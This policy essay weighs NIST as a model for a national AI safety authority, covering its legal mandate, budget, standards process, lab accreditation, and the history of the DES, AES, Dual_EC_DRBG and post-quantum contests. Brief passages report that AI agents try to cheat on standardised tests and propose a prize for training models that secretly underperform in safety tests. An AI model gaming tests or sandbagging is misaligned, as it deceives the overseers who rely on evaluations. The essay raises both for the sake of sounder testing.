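# A national standards and assessment authority for AI safety: what NIST and other cases show about mandate, competence and legitimacy

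## Standards, testing and how NIST works

A national standards and assessment authority for AI safety would be a public body that sets safety requirements for AI systems, tests systems against them, and publishes findings that companies, governments and the public can accept. In the United States, the usual model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. NIST writes encryption standards, runs public tests of face recognition software and publishes guidance on AI risk. Since 2023 it has also housed a small centre that tests AI models. In a notorious failure in 2006, NIST recommended a random-number generator that contained a backdoor.

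NIST is not a regulator and cannot ban a product, license a company or fine anyone. Businesses still follow its documents, often because someone else requires them to. Much of the argument about an AI authority is over who would require businesses to follow its documents.

### Four jobs behind one smoke alarm

Measurement science, writing standards, conformity assessment and accreditation are four separate kinds of work, but debates about AI testing tend to conflate them. Household smoke alarms illustrate the distinction, because a different organisation does each job.

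Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure things reliably and how large the error might be. In the early 2000s, NIST's fire researchers burned furniture in a manufactured home and a two-storey house and timed how quickly smoke alarms went off. Ionisation alarms reacted sooner to flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones. The researchers also found that people had far less time to escape than in similar tests in the 1970s. In a flaming fire, they had about three minutes, down from about seventeen.

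A standard sets out what an alarm must do. A private committee writes the one for American smoke alarms, UL 217, and a non-profit organisation, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes it. A later edition added fires of polyurethane foam, the filling of modern sofas, and a test with broiling hamburgers to catch alarms that go off at cooking smoke. Measurements can inform the committee's choice of how sensitive an alarm should be but cannot settle it, because a more sensitive alarm gives more warning but also more false alarms, and people disconnect alarms that keep going off when they cook.

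Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. For example, a smoke alarm manufacturer sends samples to a testing company such as UL Solutions or Intertek, whose staff light the fires the standard prescribes and record how the alarm responds. The testing company's inspectors later visit the factory to check whether it still makes the alarm they tested.

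Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board, evaluate testing companies and do not test alarms themselves. They send assessors to a company and decide whether its staff, equipment and methods are good enough for the tests it sells.

For smoke alarms, NIST does only the measurement science. State and city governments require people to install them, through building codes that call for alarms tested to UL 217. Neither NIST nor the other organisations involved can impose that requirement.

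The jobs also build on one another. A testing company cannot check a model against an unwritten standard, and a committee can hardly set a pass mark for something nobody knows how to measure. This matters for AI because its measurement is still unreliable. NIST (2026) reported in March that security benchmarks often overstate how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts, and that AI agents (models that act through software tools) try to cheat on standardised tests.

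### What Congress allows NIST to do

Congress created NIST on 3 March 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, replacing a small Office of Standard Weights and Measures. One of its early projects shows both the value of standards and their limits. When fire destroyed central Baltimore in 1904, crews from other cities found that their hoses did not fit the hydrants. The bureau collected more than 600 different hose couplings, and fire engineers agreed on a national standard. Adoption remained voluntary and was slow, and in the Oakland hills fire of 1991 visiting crews still found hydrants that their hoses did not fit.

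In 1988 Congress renamed the bureau NIST and broadened its purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, NIST is to enhance the competitiveness of American industry while remaining the lead national laboratory for measurement and calibration. These aims are compatible for most of its work. A steelmaker, for example, gains from exact measurements of steel. But an AI company may not gain from an exact measurement of how much its model would help someone make a nerve agent, and an agency with a duty to help the industry may hesitate to publish that measurement.

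Section 272 of the same title of the U.S. Code, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), lists thirteen functions and thirty-two activities for NIST. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops methods for testing materials and systems, and coordinates federal agencies' use of private standards. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of certified composition so that laboratories can check their results, and works with the states on uniform weights and measures laws. Congress used verbs such as "assist", "advise", "cooperate" and "develop" in the list, and did not include any power to license, forbid or punish.

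In cybersecurity, Congress wrote limits on NIST's role into law. Under a 2014 amendment, NIST helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, reduce cyber risks, but in that work it may not require specific solutions, products or product designs. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies may not use what companies tell NIST for this purpose to regulate them, although duties to report to regulators under other laws still apply. Companies speak more freely when what they say cannot be used to regulate them, but this also means that NIST's staff could learn of a danger from a company and have no way to pass it to a regulator as grounds for action.

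Congress can give NIST coercive powers, and has done so for building collapses. A 2002 law, passed after the World Trade Center fell, lets NIST investigators enter the site of a collapse and issue subpoenas, though they make no findings of fault. A measurement agency can therefore hold such powers, and NIST lacks legal powers over AI because legislators have chosen not to grant them.

### Laboratories, money and staff

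The head of NIST is also an under secretary of commerce, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, five laboratories and a centre for neutron research do the scientific work. The laboratories cover communications, engineering, information technology, materials and physical measurement. The Information Technology Laboratory handles encryption and cybersecurity and shares the AI work with the testing centre.

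The sums below come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors. Earmarks are funds that members of Congress assign to named outside projects.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 White House request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
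| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total budget grew by 60% in 2026, but nearly all of that growth was earmarks. Zhang (2026), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, wrote that Congress had rejected the deep cuts proposed for science agencies and given NIST a slight increase, which is a fair description of the agency's overall budget without the earmarks. That increase went to buildings, however, and funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million.

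For 2027 the White House asked for a much smaller NIST that spends more on AI. The request would end the programme that advises small manufacturers and cut about 53 million dollars from fundamental and applied metrology, while raising the AI budget from 56 million to 73 million. The House bill would keep the manufacturing programme and give the laboratories slightly less than the White House requested. Senate appropriators published their drafts only on 12 November 2026 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and the final levels are still unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

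Staff losses came faster than budget cuts. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NIST's workforce shrank by 17% in the first year of the second Trump administration. More than 700 people left. Only about 80 took the government's deferred resignation offer, which paid people until the autumn if they agreed to leave, and federal records show no completed layoffs at NIST. A hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing most of those who left.

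NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, where an AI authority would look for much of its expertise, had 289 people at the start of 2026 after losing about 89 in a year. These figures, from the laboratory's director, Kevin Stine, in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), suggest a loss of nearly a quarter. The laboratory's Computer Security Division, which had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and was then NIST's largest division, also lost its chief that year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

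AI is a small part of NIST's work. Its 2026 AI budget pays for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff, out of the 2,547 whom Congress funds directly. The 2027 budget request would add 34 AI positions, with salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for the scientists. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. At a briefing in March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

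### How NIST writes a document

NIST usually starts work on a document because Congress or the president has told it to. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for instance, contains more than 90 actions, and NIST counts over 25 that name it. NIST's staff can also start work on a gap that they or their contacts in industry have noticed.

The staff then publish a request for information in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. Anyone may answer the questions in it. In early 2026, NIST asked which security threats are specific to AI agents, how to measure the agents' security, and how to limit and monitor what they can access. It received about 400 replies and held a workshop on how agents use tools.

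NIST then publishes a draft and invites comments. For example, it took comments on AI 800-2, its draft guidelines on automated tests of AI models, until 31 March 2026. Some comments correct a word, and others reject the whole approach. NIST often posts them online. The staff revise the text, put out another draft if the subject is contested, and publish a final version, which they may reopen years later when the technology has changed.

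Most NIST documents are guidelines, but Federal Information Processing Standards bind federal agencies once the Secretary of Commerce approves them. These standards include the encryption standards that protect government data.

This process is much like a regulator's rulemaking, but the law usually does not require NIST to answer objections to its ordinary guidance. A regulator has to answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if it does not. NIST decides for itself how to handle an objection to ordinary guidance, and the objector usually has no legal case. NIST's openness is real, but it depends largely on the agency's habits and its wish to have people use the result.

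In a pilot project, NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early versions of AI standards that it releases for comment and then plans to submit to private standards bodies. It has released outlines for two, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting models and the data behind them. The private bodies finish the standards because American law gives them the leading role.

### Private bodies write most US standards

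In many countries the state directs the writing of standards. The Auditor Online, a trade publication for auditors, describes the American approach as market-driven and private-led, and adds that thousands of federal employees take part in the private committees. Engineering societies, trade associations and specialist publishers such as ASTM International and UL Standards & Engagement write the standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits these developers and approves their standards as American National Standards. In ANSI's bulletin for February 2026, the calls for comment on new proposals start on page 18 and run for more than twenty pages.

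Congress put this arrangement into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Under section 12(d), federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, and must consult those bodies. An agency may use other standards if the private ones conflict with the law or are otherwise impractical, but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and rules.

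The detailed instructions are in Circular A-119, which OMB last revised in January 2016. OMB gave practical reasons for the preference. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, sellers do not have to make one product for the government and another for everyone else, and agencies get the benefit of private expertise. A private text does not qualify merely because a private body published it. The process behind it must have five attributes:

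- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, under procedures they can see.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body has written procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts and resolves objections impartially.
- Appeals: participants can challenge the way the body followed its procedures.
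- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering objections fairly.

OMB's notes on the revision show that this wording was a compromise. An earlier version would have promised a chance to participate "at all stages" and "full access" to other participants' views, but OMB softened both after commenters complained of the burden. OMB explained that it wanted an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals. On the requirement for balance, it accepted the argument that the main purpose is to keep any one interest from dominating.

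These are good rules for running a committee, but they leave some problems unsolved. Following a committee for three years takes money and patience, which manufacturers have and consumer groups and academics seldom do. A committee can therefore be open to everybody and still consist mostly of people from the industry. Reading the finished standard can also cost money, since many standards bodies depend on selling copies. This becomes awkward when an agency writes a private standard into a regulation. ASTM, which sells standards itself, notes that the circular encourages agencies to consider what the public must pay for access, and OMB speaks well of free read-only copies online.

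Time is probably the greater difficulty for AI, because consensus among competitors often takes years and the most capable models change every few months. Under the 1995 Act, an agency could argue that waiting is "impractical" and use its own standard or one from NIST instead. An AI authority that relied on that exception would move faster but lose the broad agreement that makes companies willing to follow a standard they dislike.

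### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A voluntary standard is one that its author cannot enforce. Others can, and they do it in several ways.

Government purchasing is the most direct way NIST's standards gain force. The US government will not normally buy a product for encrypting sensitive data until NIST has validated the encryption inside it. Companies can legally sell unvalidated products to private customers, but few suppliers want to give up the federal market. The government can also remove this pressure quickly. In a September 2022 memorandum, OMB made NIST's guidance on secure software close to compulsory by ordering agencies to obtain a statement from their software suppliers that they followed it. LexBlog reports that OMB later reversed the order in Memorandum M-26-05 and left each agency to judge whether it needs such assurances.

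Legislators can also write a standard into law, as building codes do with UL 217, or reward people who follow one. A 2018 Ohio law does not require businesses to follow NIST's cybersecurity framework, but it gives them a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to that framework or a similar one.

Contracts extend standards further down the supply chain. The Defense Department requires contractors who handle sensitive information to meet a set of NIST security requirements, and the contractors must require the same of their subcontractors. A machine shop with ten employees may therefore have to meet NIST requirements because of a contract that a much larger company signed.

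The last way is liability. When someone sues over an injury, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what reasonable care looks like, though not conclusive in either direction. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they might have avoided with working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not yet supply them, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, an AI company that met every published standard could still lose in court, while one that ignored them all would have to explain why its conduct was still reasonable.

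### Accrediting laboratories

NIST accredits some laboratories itself through the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which it has run since 1976. A laboratory applies for accreditation in particular tests, pays a fee and submits its procedures. Assessors then visit to judge it against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence, by watching staff work, inspecting equipment and reading records. The laboratory also takes proficiency tests, in which it measures samples whose correct values the organisers know. It must correct any faults the assessors find before it is accredited, and further visits follow at intervals. NVLAP covers laboratories that look for asbestos, check radiation badges, examine voting machines and test encryption products.

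Encryption shows how standards, testing and validation fit together. NIST writes the standard. A private laboratory with NVLAP accreditation tests the product, and the manufacturer pays for the test. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then review the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, validate the product. The weak point has been the review, in which NIST's staff read hundreds of pages for each product. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that the thirty most recent validations had taken 348 days on average. David Hawes, the programme's manager, said that the agency had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and would have cut it further without the staff losses. The aim is to get the process down to days.

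A 348-day wait is a nuisance for a maker of encryption hardware, but an AI model could be obsolete by then. More fundamentally, accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a given test properly, not that the test is any good. Until there are agreed tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, an accreditor would have little basis for assessing the laboratories that test them.

### Who checks NIST

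Congress comes first among NIST's overseers because it controls the agency's funding and statute. It holds hearings, sets conditions on spending and expects notice before NIST reorganises itself. It also funds other watchdogs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for its November 2026 draft provides money for inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal departments. It also instructs agencies to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the data it needs to review project costs and delays. GAO can only recommend changes, but NIST's 2027 budget submission devotes ten pages to what NIST has done about recommendations from GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general.

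NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology has at least nine members. Under the U.S. Code's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2024), NIST's director appoints them and a majority must come from American industry. Before 1988 a visiting committee inspected the bureau every year and reported on the efficiency of its scientific work and the condition of its equipment. The U.S. Code describes today's committee as NIST's private sector policy adviser, and its annual report, which reaches Congress through the Secretary of Commerce, must identify research that could help American companies compete. This arrangement is sensible for a laboratory that serves manufacturers, but it would be an odd one for a body that judges AI companies, because the director would choose the overseers and most of them would come from the industry being tested.

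The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, provide the most thorough technical review of NIST. Since 1959 their panels of outside scientists have visited NIST's laboratories and published assessments of the quality of its research. They sometimes review the buildings too. In 2023 a committee reported that failing buildings were damaging NIST's science, which helps to explain the extra maintenance money in 2026.

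All these overseers look at the agency as a whole. A company that thinks NIST has published something false about its product can instead ask NIST for a correction under the Information Quality Act and appeal within the agency, but courts have generally declined to enforce that right. This has done little harm while NIST's findings have carried no direct penalty. If a bad result could keep an AI model off the market, developers would reasonably demand a proper appeal.

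### Mandate, technical competence and legitimacy

Three questions can be put to NIST's work in each field, and to the other bodies that people propose as models for AI.

Mandate concerns what the body may do and which legal instrument gives it that task or power. The instrument matters as much as the task because only Congress can repeal a statute, while the officials who issued a memorandum can withdraw it whenever they want, as the software suppliers found.

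Technical competence covers the staff, money, computing power, sound methods and access to AI systems that the body needs to reach correct findings. Access is rarely a problem with ordinary products, since a fire researcher can buy a smoke alarm in a shop. But an unreleased AI model exists only on computers its developer controls, so an assessor without legal powers sees only what the developer agrees to show.

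Legitimacy concerns why the people affected by the body's judgements accept them. Their grounds include lawful authority, a fair hearing, published reasons and a way to correct errors. Circular A-119 provides most of these for standards writing. They are harder to provide for testing, because some test material has to stay secret. If an assessor published all its questions, developers could train their models to pass. But a company that fails a partly secret test will want to know why it should believe the result.

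## Encryption standards: open competitions and the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor

NIST has already had to ask people to trust judgements about encryption that they could not fully check. Its standards protect bank transfers, medical records and government files, and it has developed them with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets. The NSA therefore has reasons to want both strong and weak encryption standards, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reasons are behind a particular piece of advice.

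### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and only someone with the key can easily unscramble it. IBM submitted the only serious candidate, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The bureau published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977 with a 56-bit key, down from 128 bits in an earlier IBM cipher. The tables that do most of the scrambling had also changed, and neither IBM nor the government would explain how they had chosen the new ones.

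Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables. They also thought the key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford cryptographers, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try all 72 quadrillion keys in about a day.

They were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. But the tables turned out to be unusually good. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack since 1974, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. For most of two decades, people had suspected sabotage in sound design work because nobody outside could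 check it.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard contest

NIST announced in January 1997 that it would replace DES. It published draft requirements, took public comments and held a workshop before formally calling for ciphers that September. Every candidate had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and the winning designers had to give up royalties. NIST would judge security first, then cost (mainly speed and memory use), then qualities such as simplicity and how well the cipher suited different kinds of hardware. The longer keys addressed the old complaint that DES keys were too short. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

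Fifteen candidates met the requirements in 1998. NIST published them all and invited everyone to attack them, and the rival teams had the strongest reason to try. At the first conference, cryptographers from several of those teams wrote up an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, on the day its designers presented it. Over the following year, researchers found attacks on some other entries, and others proved too slow to be useful. In August 1999 NIST cut the list to five: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Twofish from a group around the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, Serpent from a British, Israeli and Danish team, and Rijndael from two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

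Nobody broke any of the five finalists, so the last choice was a matter of judgement. At a conference in April 2000, 86 attendees rated Rijndael favourably, compared with 59 for Serpent and 13 for MARS. NIST thought Serpent had the larger safety margin, but Rijndael ran fast on almost everything from smart cards to servers. NIST chose Rijndael that October, gave its reasons in a report of more than a hundred pages, and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

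People who preferred Serpent could see exactly where they disagreed with NIST. The NSA published its measurements of how fast the finalists ran in hardware, so its part was visible too. It also helped that the winners were foreigners with no ties to American intelligence. In 2003 the US government approved AES for top secret data. The best published attack on the full cipher is still only about four times faster than trying every key.

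### How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

A secret key is only as secure as the random numbers used to generate it. Programs get these numbers from a random bit generator, which turns a secret starting number into a long stream of output that looks random. In June 2006 NIST recommended four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. A rule for adding points lets a computer add together s copies of a point Q, and the result, written sQ, is another point on the curve. Computing sQ from s and Q takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from Q and sQ on an ordinary computer.

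The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It computes sQ and outputs the x-coordinate, without the first 16 of its 256 bits.
2. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new s.

Without s, an observer should be unable to predict anything. But suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person takes one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Each gives a possible x-coordinate, and the curve's equation then gives the point (up to a sign that makes no difference). One of these points is sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

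d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The attacker can now calculate all later output, and checks which guess was right by comparing it with the next few bytes. About 32 bytes of output are enough.

If P and Q were ordinary numbers, say Q = 5 and P = 15, then d would be 3. Someone who saw 5 × s could multiply it by 3 to get 15 × s without knowing s. Anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, nobody can do that division, so only the people who chose the points are likely to know d, because they could have picked d first and calculated P from it.

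When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website exchange some random values unencrypted. If the same generator then produces the secret key, an eavesdropper who recorded those values and knows d can work out the key, though the generator remains secure against everyone else.

### From standard to withdrawal

To rule out a backdoor, a designer would have derived the points by a public procedure that left no room for choosing d. NIST's document gave no such procedure for Q. In emails that NIST later released, one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked in 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, a contractor on the same project, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it another way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public.

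The generator was also far slower than the alternatives, and academic cryptographers had shown before the standard came out that its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the attack using d in a short talk at the Crypto conference. They did not claim that anyone knew d. Bruce Schneier wrote about the problem in *Wired* that November and advised people not to use the generator.

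NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for six more years. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to pass federal validation. RSA Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, had already made the generator the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included this default setting. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

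In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describing a programme costing about $250 million a year whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The *Times* identified Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Within days NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment, and in April 2014 it removed the generator. The NSA has never admitted that it held the secret value d, though its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that continuing to support the generator after 2007 had been regrettable.

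Intruders can also take over a backdoor. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In December 2015 the company disclosed unauthorised code in its software, and researchers found that intruders had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Anyone who knew the number matching the new Q could read the traffic.

The damage spread to work unrelated to the generator. NIST had just finished a contest for a new hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. In August 2013, its staff proposed making the winner faster by reducing its very large safety margin. Its designers thought this reasonable. After the Snowden reports, many cryptographers would not accept any late reduction in security from NIST, and the agency dropped the idea that autumn.

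### What the 2014 review found

NIST asked the advisers on its Visiting Committee to examine how the agency developed encryption standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, among them Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer. It published their individual reports along with its own in July 2014.

The committee's report includes NIST's own account of the failure. People raised the problems with Dual_EC_DRBG several times, formally and informally, while the standard was being written, and the team discussed them but did not do enough. NIST blamed its trust in the NSA's expertise, its reliance on a small community that took little notice of outsiders, team dynamics, and poor record-keeping over several years. Openness alone would not have been enough in this case, because NIST's staff received the comments but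 gave more weight to the NSA's assurances.

The committee concluded that NIST may take the NSA's advice but must be able to judge it and reject it when necessary. It recommended hiring more cryptographers so that NIST could do this. It also wanted NIST to document its decisions, work more closely with academics and use open competitions where possible.

NIST could not stop consulting the NSA, because federal law requires it to. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress made NIST responsible for protecting unclassified federal systems, partly to keep the NSA from taking charge of them, but told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a working group with three members from each. Current law lists the NSA among the agencies that NIST must consult, so that its standards fit with those for classified systems. In May 2014 a House committee voted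 to take the NSA off the list, but the bill never became law. There is a sensible case for keeping the NSA on it, since the NSA employs far more cryptographers than NIST and sometimes knows of unpublished attacks, as it did with DES.

The reform therefore changed how NIST handles advice. After two public drafts, NIST published its process for developing encryption standards in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977. The document sets out nine principles, including transparency, openness, balance, integrity and technical merit. Under it, NIST names the authors of its encryption publications, including any from the NSA, publishes the comments it receives on drafts, reviews its standards regularly and prefers competitions for important new algorithms. These rules address most of what went wrong in 2006. But NIST wrote them and can rewrite them, and outsiders cannot enforce them in court. NIST still decides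 in private how far to trust the NSA.

### The post-quantum contest

The first big test of the new process, a search for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers, was already starting. Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, and it depends on hard problems such as factoring large numbers. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could solve the problems behind the methods now in common use. *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), dates the search to 2016.

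Teams from around the world submitted 82 proposals by the November 2017 deadline, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It cut these to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in 2020, publishing its reasons each time. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a page the agency keeps up to date, lists six public conferences on the contest between April 2018 and September 2025.

Public attacks eliminated some prominent candidates. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four others for further study, including SIKE, which had attractively small keys and relied on maps between elliptic curves. Less than four weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven, published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version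 in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers had thought relevant. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

Neither NIST's staff nor anyone else had found the flaw in the eleven years since the basic idea behind SIKE appeared. The process worked because NIST had held SIKE back for more study and because two outsiders had an incentive to attack it and were free to publish. But it is a little unsettling that a design could be studied by experts for years and then broken in an hour, because confidence in the winning algorithms also rests on experts having failed to break them.

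NIST (2024) announced the first three final standards on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to start switching as soon as possible. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. Two years earlier, the NSA had based the requirements for its own classified networks on NIST's selections, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022). If the NSA knew of a hole in these algorithms, it would be taking a large risk by using them to protect military secrets.

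Daniel Bernstein, an American cryptographer who had worked on competing entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. In 2023 he argued that a faulty calculation had led NIST to overstate the strength of the smallest version of ML-KEM. Dustin Moody, who led the contest at NIST, disagreed. Other cryptographers could follow the dispute over the calculation because NIST had published its reasoning, but Bernstein had to go to court over its correspondence with the NSA.

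### AI finds new attacks in late 2026

In October 2026 NIST published its final plan for replacing the older methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan identifies the standards that products must abandon and those that must replace them.

On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results on lattices, the basis of both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical lattice problem, an attacker sees many equations with secret unknowns, but every answer is slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if the answers were exact, but it fails because of the small errors. To save space, NIST's standards use equations with a repeating pattern, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

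Anthropic's models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, explains why this does not break the standards. The attack becomes efficient relative to older ones only as the patterned blocks grow, and NIST's standards fix the block size at 256 and add more blocks to increase security. At the sizes in use, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, but whether it will ever become practical is an open question. They advised people to keep switching to the standards, choose the higher security levels and combine methods based on different mathematics.

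Two days later the NSA told the owners and suppliers of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. The White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said jointly the same day that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 in any case.

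The agencies did not name the affected systems, and many people assumed they meant the lattice results. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that this was wrong. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet, but not in NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

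NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anyone with the training can check that judgement for the lattice papers, as CIRG's members did, but the public has to rely on two companies and the government for the undisclosed weaknesses. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since publishing an attack on encryption that billions of people still use would help criminals. Still, it puts users roughly where they were with DES, when the people who understood the best attacks could not discuss them.

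The episode also shows that the contest left NIST with only one finished post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM. In 2025 the agency chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup, but Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that it is still unfinished. CIRG wants NIST to prioritize more varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. NIST's Computer Security Division, which would have to do this work, has lost staff, and NIST's last contest took nearly eight years to produce a standard.

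### How far the comparison with AI goes

The use of attackers to test encryption offers a precedent for AI. The designers of Magenta, Rainbow and SIKE were competent and believed in their work, and it took outsiders to show them that they were wrong. AI developers are no better placed to judge their own safeguards. NIST also got much expert labour at little cost, because breaking a rival's cipher makes a cryptographer's reputation. An AI authority could attract similar help if it gave independent researchers access to models and let them publish what they found. It could also usefully adopt CIRG's suggestion that AI companies report which encryption systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each, since a failed attack is weak evidence of security unless people know how hard the attacker tried.

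But a cipher is much easier to judge than an AI model. AES is a fixed set of instructions that fits in a short document and has not changed since 2001. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and the model's behaviour depends on the instructions, software tools and data that each customer adds. A finding about one version in one setting may not apply to another version or setting.

Failure is also clearly defined for a cipher. An attack counts if it recovers the key, or tells the output from random data, with less work than the designers promised. When Castryck and Decru published their program, anyone could run it to confirm that it broke SIKE, and no one had to decide whether the break was serious enough. But if someone gets an AI model to explain part of a weapon's design, experts can disagree about how much the answer would help a real attacker, and testing it in a laboratory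 could itself be dangerous. They can also disagree about how much help is too much, which open attacks can't settle.

NIST also had more time than an AI authority would have. It could spend years watching candidates fail because it needed only a few winners and people could use older ciphers in the meantime. AI companies release their models while testing is still going on, and the authority would have to judge each one.

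An open competition might therefore work better for evaluating safety tests than for evaluating models. A proposed test is fixed, like a cipher, and people can demonstrate its failures. For example, NIST could publish a method for detecting models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, and offer a prize to anyone who trains a model to underperform without being detected.

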